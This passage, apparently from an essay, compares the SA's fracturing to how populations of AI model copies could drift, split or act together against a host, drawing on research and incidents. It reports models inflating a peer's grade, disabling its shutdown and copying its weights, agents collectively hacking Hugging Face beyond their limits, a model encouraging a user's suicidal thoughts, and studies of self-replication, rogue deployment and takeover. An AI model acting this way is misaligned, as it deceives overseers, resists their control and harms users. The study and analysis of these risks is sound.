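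All four models drifted to some degree. When the goal was profit and the instructions merely stated it, drift scores ran from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete drift. Telling the models firmly that profit was their only goal removed most of the drift. They had more trouble keeping to their goal when the instructions told them to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

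Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents lost track of instructions that lay far back in their context. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with one word repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random text, the drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests the agents were imitating what they had already done. But most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

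Newer models resist this pressure much better, but they can pick up drift from others. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured drift by the money in the wrong shares:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in shares that fit the goal − money in shares that don't) ÷ total budget

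An agent with 70 percent of its budget in the right shares and 30 percent in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.3 (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4). Over 30 quarters of pressure, drift stayed at or very near zero for every model except the old GPT-4o mini.

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o mini. Each model saw the original instructions, followed by 30 quarters in which GPT-4o mini had gradually abandoned them. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept pursuing the wrong goal. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually recognised the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 kept to its assigned goal consistently across the experiments. Results also varied a good deal between runs of the same model, which received slightly different news and share prices. Menon and colleagues conclude that small changes in context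 can determine whether an agent resists drifting from its goal.

Shulman's plan is to replace copies before their values drift. This works only if a new copy does not have to read its predecessor's history, because long records can also pass on bad habits.

The risk depends on the task. In a second simulation, agents ranked patients in an emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first. Most recovered well after taking over from a drifting agent, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund. Both simulations offered only two goals, so the right choice was always fairly clear. A political organiser who has to compromise with allies rarely has such a clear standard, so it would be harder to tell when a copy had drifted.

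### Drifting out of character

Copies can also change how they behave towards people. Developers train a model to play a particular character, usually a helpful and honest assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three openly available models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average when the model behaved normally. This gave a direction they call the assistant axis, and a model's position along it shows how close it is to its usual character.

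Coding and practical questions kept the models in their assistant character. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and conversations that pushed the models to reflect on their own workings moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues reduced harmful answers without harming the models' abilities by keeping the activations within their normal range. They conclude that training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character.

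These models are small by current standards, and the strongest models may drift less. If the pattern holds for them, copies that keep a movement's accounts would stay alike, while copies that comfort frightened members or argue with doubters, which a movement also needs, would be more likely to change. A movement that runs the model on its own machines could access its activations and correct the drift as Lu and colleagues did, but one that rents a model from a company normally has no such access.

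### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its agents belong to many different people, whereas the copies in a laboratory group are all set up by one experimenter. They run on a limited number of language models but have different instructions and histories. They post, comment and vote in topical forums called "submolts". *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents.

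The longest of these studies, *MoltNet* (2026), followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards. They adopted the norms of the communities they posted in and enforced them across community boundaries. Their behaviour only weakly matched the personalities they had declared, which suggests that the setting influenced them more than those descriptions did. Communities with their own norms could become factions, but an agent that enforces a forum's rules is not yet working against anyone. Members of a faction also need some attachment to one another, but these agents showed little emotional response to each other and seldom kept up a dialogue.

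Other research supports this doubt about how social the site was. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the activity may be a thin imitation of human social media, without sustained exchange, or that agents may have a social life that looks very different from ours. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that attention was also extremely unequal, with the top tenth of posts receiving 96.64 percent of all upvotes. Agents could therefore have come to sound alike by copying the same successful posts.

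It is also uncertain how much of the content came from agents. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that Moltbook had weak or no checks on whether an agent or a person was operating an account, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes a site with no human users taking part. An owner can also tell an agent what to post. A manifesto on Moltbook may therefore be a person's joke, and even one posted by an agent may only reflect its owner's instructions.

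The most useful test of whether copies stay alike would compare accounts running the same model with accounts running different models in the same forum. If agents with the same weights agreed more often than the others, the weights would explain some of that agreement. Without that comparison, the common norms on Moltbook are better evidence that agents adapt to their surroundings than that copies stay alike.

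### Protecting other models

A group of copies would be harder to break up if its members protected each other from the host. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, report that models sometimes protect other AI agents without being told to. In one test, an agent had to grade another agent's work, which the researchers had made bad enough to fail, knowing that a low score would get the other agent shut down. All eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, protected the other agent in at least some cases across the tests, by inflating its score, changing a setting to disable its shutdown or copying its weights to a different server. The rates reached 99 percent in the most extreme condition.

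An agent was more protective of another agent if records showed that the other had been a good partner. Potter and colleagues suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Solidarity would be important evidence for the copy-clan argument, so it matters which explanation is right.

An independent replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the same models and confirmed that they favour their partners, and good partners most. It did not confirm the size of the effect, and its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose his job after a low score. Across the four models in this test, protection for the human did not differ significantly from protection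 for the AI, which is evidence against solidarity among AIs.

The models may therefore have been reluctant to harm a colleague of any kind. Some copies of Claude openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical, so the host would at least know that they objected. A host that uses one agent to grade another still has reason to worry, since the grader may lie out of kindness. But a challenger could not rely on that kindness to make the copies loyal. Copies that protect whoever has worked well with them might also protect the host's staff, and copies with different work histories would protect different colleagues.

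### Instructions, context and weights

Copies can differ because they receive different instructions, accumulate different contexts, or no longer have the same weights. A leader who wants to keep them alike would have to address each cause differently.

Instructions are the easiest thing to change, but models vary in whose instructions they follow. Menon and colleagues gave agents a standing instruction to maximise profit, then a user message asking them to minimise emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini kept to the standing instruction in every run. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did what the user asked. A leader who sent out copies of a model like the last two could lose control of many of them to anyone able to message them.

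A long history can also make a new instruction ineffective. In another test, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its standing instructions to make emissions the goal. Qwen3 and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Restarting a copy removes this history, but leaders would not always want that, because context can also make copies more alike. The agents in the naming game differed only in which partners they had met, and those meetings led them to a common letter. Copies may grow more alike if they deal mainly with each other, but are more likely to diverge if each deals with different people.

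Copies that run from one file have the same weights, but developers keep replacing the file, and differences in weights survive a restart. When Ashery and colleagues started groups of Llama 3 agents with every agent using Q, the groups kept it indefinitely. Groups of Llama 3.1, the next version from the same company, switched from Q to M at once, without any committed minority. The peer-preservation replication followed a small open model, OLMo 3, through its later training. The combined rate of misconduct fell only slightly, from 16.3 to 15.1 percent, but attempts to copy out another agent's weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percent, and behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0 percent. If a movement upgraded half of its copies, the two halves might misbehave about equally often but in different ways.

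A movement might not know that its AI system had been upgraded. When Potter and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same set-up, the results no longer matched their published ones. The replication's explanation is that Google may have changed something without changing the model's name, though nobody outside the company can check.

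## How the SA split and how a population of copies could split

An unnoticed upgrade could make half of a movement's copies differ from the other half, but differences alone don't break a movement. Many stormtroopers disagreed with Hitler about the use of force for years before any of them stormed a party office. A fracture, meaning a split into parts that work against each other or against the leader, also requires something to fight over. The SA had at least six things to fight over, and some have closer counterparts among copies than others.

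### Six causes and their counterparts

Stennes's men wanted more money, and he wanted three seats in the Reichstag. Copies draw no wages, but a copy with its own task has a score to gain and a limited budget to spend. Clashing tasks can put copies on opposite sides, as they did in Anthropic's office market. The OpenAI agents in July 2026 also had separate tasks, and Wijk and colleagues found small signs of private interest among them. Some agents with the same task formed teams. Two agents agreed to restore each other's files if either one crashed. Another considered hiding a method from the group until it had finished using it, apparently because heavy use might lead someone to fix the flaw. None of this came near a revolt. Copies might compete to be the one the host keeps running, which would be the closest equivalent to a fight over posts, but that is so far only a thought experiment.

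Stennes and Röhm were dangerous because thousands of men took orders from them. The July group also had a dominant coordinator, but there is little sign that other agents were committed to following it. On 11 July, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join an attack on Hugging Face under different coordinators. The old coordinator also assigned some agents to the attack, in case the company's machines were connected to the programs in the test. Those agents found no connection, and the coordinator seems to have stopped pursuing the attack. So investigators have observed a dominant coordinator, but not one with a personal following, and nobody has seen a coordinator lead its followers against the rest of a group.

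The longest quarrel in the SA was over whether it should be a campaign force or a revolutionary army. The organisation Stennes founded after his expulsion complained that the Nazis would become "just another coalition party". Copies would most likely end up with rival missions because they received different instructions. This could easily happen, since experiments have shown that some models follow a user's message even when it contradicts their standing instructions. A deeper split, in which copies with the same instructions disagree about what their shared goal requires, is still hypothetical. The July agents disagreed about methods, such as whether to email a researcher, but one veto settled that question. They also had only five days for a split to develop, while the SA's dispute lasted nearly a decade.

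The SA took in men faster than it could make them reliable, especially after January 1933. A population of copies can grow even faster, but the agents OpenAI added on 10 and 11 July caused no such trouble, and those that found the board during the attack joined in very quickly. Copies of a newer model version would be a better counterpart to the SA's late recruits, since they might not share the older copies' tendencies, as two versions of Llama behaved differently in the naming game. However, copies of two different models worked together on the July board, so different weights don't have to divide a group. A split between old and new versions of one model is a reasonable but unconfirmed prediction.

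The SA also had an armed rival, the SS, whose leaders wanted the SA to fall. The nearest counterpart is a second group of AI systems that monitors the first. OpenAI ran monitoring systems over the July transcripts to look for severe deception, and its researchers told Wijk and colleagues that they had found nothing notable so far. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that read the transcripts had a similar role. All these systems were investigators rather than rivals. Himmler hoped that destroying Röhm would make the SS independent, whereas a monitoring copy gains nothing by exposing another unless the host rewards it. Nobody has observed two groups of copies competing for the same leader's favour.

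Finally, Brüning's government may have paid Stennes to make trouble. An outsider who wants to take over copies may not need money, only a way to write to them. Tests have shown that this can work on some models. The July agents also accepted assignments from senders whose identity they couldn't check, and may have taken these messages for instructions. There is no sign that an outsider took advantage of this. Stennes brought over only about 2 percent of the SA, but a message that turned one copy might turn nearly every copy that read it.

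### Ten defectors or a thousand

Suppose a leader relies on 1,000 copies, and each has a 1 percent chance of defecting, either by informing on the group or by working for the other side. On average, 10 will defect, but the risk can vary greatly depending on how closely the copies' choices are linked.

If each copy decides independently, the chance that none defects is:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or 0.004 percent

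If the copies all make the same choice, they are in effect making one decision, so there is a 99 percent chance that none defects and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. Between these extremes, the copies might form ten groups of 100, with every copy in a group making the same choice. The chance that no group defects is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent.

| | Average number of defectors | Chance that none defects | Likely result if any do |
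|---|---|---|---|
| **Each copy decides independently** | 10 | 0.004% | About 10 scattered copies |
| **Ten groups of 100, each acting as one** | 10 | 90% | One group of 100 |
| **All copies act as one** | 10 | 99% | All 1,000 |

Ten scattered defectors would hardly reduce the group's labour, but they would ruin a secret plan. Copies that decide independently are therefore the greatest danger to a conspiracy, while a leader who depends on his copies to stay in power is most at risk if they all act together. The case of ten groups is the closest to a split, because there are enough defectors to form a faction and loyal copies remain to oppose them.

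Shared weights make copies more likely to act as one. Copies with the same weights and the same context have the same tendencies, so an order or argument that changes one copy's mind will probably change the others'. They may still differ a little, because such systems usually choose their words partly at random. Different contexts make copies more likely to decide independently. One copy may have read an email that makes the plan look criminal, while another has spent the week arranging train tickets. Copies that do the same job could decide alike but differ from other groups. All the bookkeepers might refuse to forge the accounts, for example, while the copies that write leaflets notice nothing wrong.

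Copies can also come to act alike if their contexts all contain the same news. In July, about 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose rapidly to more than 90 percent. No one can tell whether the shared weights or the shared messages mattered more. Even with both in common, at least one agent refused to take part.

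A real population would probably face both shared and independent risks of defection. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance that a shared fault makes every copy defect, and that otherwise each copy has a 0.5 percent chance of defecting independently. The average is still about 10 defectors. The group could hardly keep a secret, because the chance that nobody defects is only about 0.7 percent. Its leader would also face a 1-in-200 chance of losing every copy at once.

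Linked choices also make loyalty harder to measure. If 1,000 independent copies go through a crisis and none defects, their leader can be fairly sure that each copy's risk of defecting was well below 1 percent. If the copies act as one, he has seen only one decision, and even if the risk was 20 percent, he would most likely have seen no defections.

### Cutting off money and cutting off power

Stennes's second revolt collapsed when the party cut off the rebels' funds, but the rebels could still act. Stennes founded a rival organisation, and in 1933 he left Germany and became a military adviser to Chiang Kai-shek in China. By contrast, an AI copy whose host stops it can do nothing until somebody starts it again.

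Even copies that are still running can lose most of their power when an outsider withdraws access, whereas a stormtrooper who lost his allowance could still go to the party office and complain. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, it also asked Modal, a cloud company, to shut them out of a customer's rented system that they had broken into. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that noticed their login details no longer worked. Two decided to wait, one of them because it thought the service might be overloaded. Another told the board that its line of work was dead.

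The host may depend on the copies too. On 4 July so many agents were using OpenAI's package store that it broke down. The company paused some evaluations while it investigated, replaced the store on 6 July and approved new experiments the next day. By the following afternoon, agents were already using the new store to send each other messages. OpenAI could have kept its agents switched off for longer, but it wanted its test results. A challenger's copies might survive for some time because they also did useful work for their host.

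### Computing power of their own

Copies would be much harder to stop if they ran on machines that no single host controlled. To do that, they would need the model's weights, computers powerful enough to run them, and some way to keep using those computers after the owners noticed. The July agents got only a small part of this. The customer's system at Modal let them run programs and reach the internet more easily, but running a few programs takes far less computing power than running a large model.

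The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a benchmark called RepliBench to test the separate skills a model would need to replicate on its own. In an earlier round of tests, the best models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto it. A model that lacks any of these skills probably can't replicate on its own, though AISI does not claim that a model with all of them could. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which includes results from the third quarter of 2025, describes several of the skills as improving, but only in controlled and simplified settings.

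Copies inside an AI company start with a considerable advantage because the weights and chips are already there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether such copies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they monitored those models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months. The companies could keep non-public details out of the report or quietly withdraw, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement that nothing important is missing.

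The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes experiments by Palisade Research, a security lab, in which agents broke into test computers and started working copies of themselves there. The best models' success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in a year. In one run, an agent left copies in four countries, which would make it much harder to shut them all down. But the computers had weak defences, and the researchers had told the agents which ones to attack.

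Some of the new copies also ran a different model from the agent that made them. Agents running on closed models such as Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them install Qwen, an openly available model. A Claude agent that spread this way could not assume that its recruits shared its goals, so it would lose the main advantage that theorists expect a copy clan to have.

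Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who had no part in the experiments, doubts that the results would carry over to well-defended networks. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compares many such test environments to "soft jelly". He also points out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous.

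Smaller models would be easier to hide. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* covers the most recent tests, which Anthropic announced on 12 October 2026. Anthropic studied whether models could spread through poorly secured, internet-connected household devices. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some of the security. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Anthropic expects them to replicate without help by the end of 2026. They would probably spread slowly, but no one could switch them all off from one place.

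For now, a challenger would have to choose between copies that are easy to hide and copies that are good at organising. A model small enough to run on a household device may be able to copy itself but be of little use as an organiser. A model that could plan a campaign needs hardware whose owner is likely to notice the loss. This trade-off will shrink as small models improve. A human faction can already take a simpler route by downloading an openly available model and running it on computers rented or bought in its own name. No developer can then switch the copies off, though the police can still seize the computers.

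### Purging people and stopping copies

Hitler needed the SS, the Gestapo and the army's support to purge the SA, but whoever hosts the copies of an AI system needs far less cooperation to shut them down. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that most of the agents had run on, and barred its own researchers from using it.

A host can do this only if it knows where the copies are and knows that it has a reason to stop them. OpenAI's staff apparently did not know they had a reason when they replaced the package store in early July. If copies were running on machines in four countries, no single host could stop them all, and the authorities would need something like the cooperation that Hitler needed in 1934.

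The host must also be able to do without the copies. By the summer of 1934 Hitler had no more elections to fight and no opposing parties to drive off the streets, so he could do without much of the SA. A company that used one model for its software, accounts and security would lose all three as soon as it stopped every copy. It might hesitate for as long as Hitler did, even though stopping the copies would take no violence.

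Killing some of the SA's leaders also made the survivors more obedient. Stopping some copies can have that effect only if the others find out. The July agents learned from one another's failures. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, apparently after a risky experiment on their own systems, and another agent warned the group not to continue. But a copy that starts later would need a record of such events to learn from them.

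Stopping misbehaving copies is also easier than replacing them with better ones. Hitler could put a different man in Röhm's place, but new copies run the same model as the old ones. If the trouble came from something the old copies had read, the host can start new ones without it. If it came from the weights, the new copies will have the same fault, and the host has to retrain the model or use a different one.

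### When the whole group turns on its patron

When a population of copies fractures, some of them stay loyal. A human patron who relies on copies also has to worry that they will all turn on him together, which is closer to what leaders feared from the SA under Röhm. A fracture is more dangerous for a misaligned AI system with no human patron, because copies on the losing side could inform the host.

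The SA never turned on Hitler as a body, but copies of an AI system might be much more likely to act together. If developers had trained a model to refuse to help with a coup, every copy might refuse the same order at the same time, leaving the plotter with no followers. Alternatively, a misaligned model might serve him only until its copies controlled the computers, and then they might all stop obeying him.

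Nobody has seen a group of copies turn on a human leader in this way. The rush to attack Hugging Face shows that most of a group can disregard its host's limits within hours, but those agents were trying to get a passing score, not to remove anyone. The attack is therefore evidence that copies can disobey together, but much weaker evidence that they would seize power from the person they serve.

A patron who owns the computers can stop the copies if he notices in time, but then he has no followers left. To avoid this, he could divide the work between two unrelated models, each guarding him against the other. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of turning on him, the chance that both did would be only 1 in 10,000. But the chance that at least one did would nearly double, to about 2 percent, and he would have to keep two armed groups from fighting each other. He could use human guards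 instead, but he would have to recruit and pay them, and they could refuse his orders.
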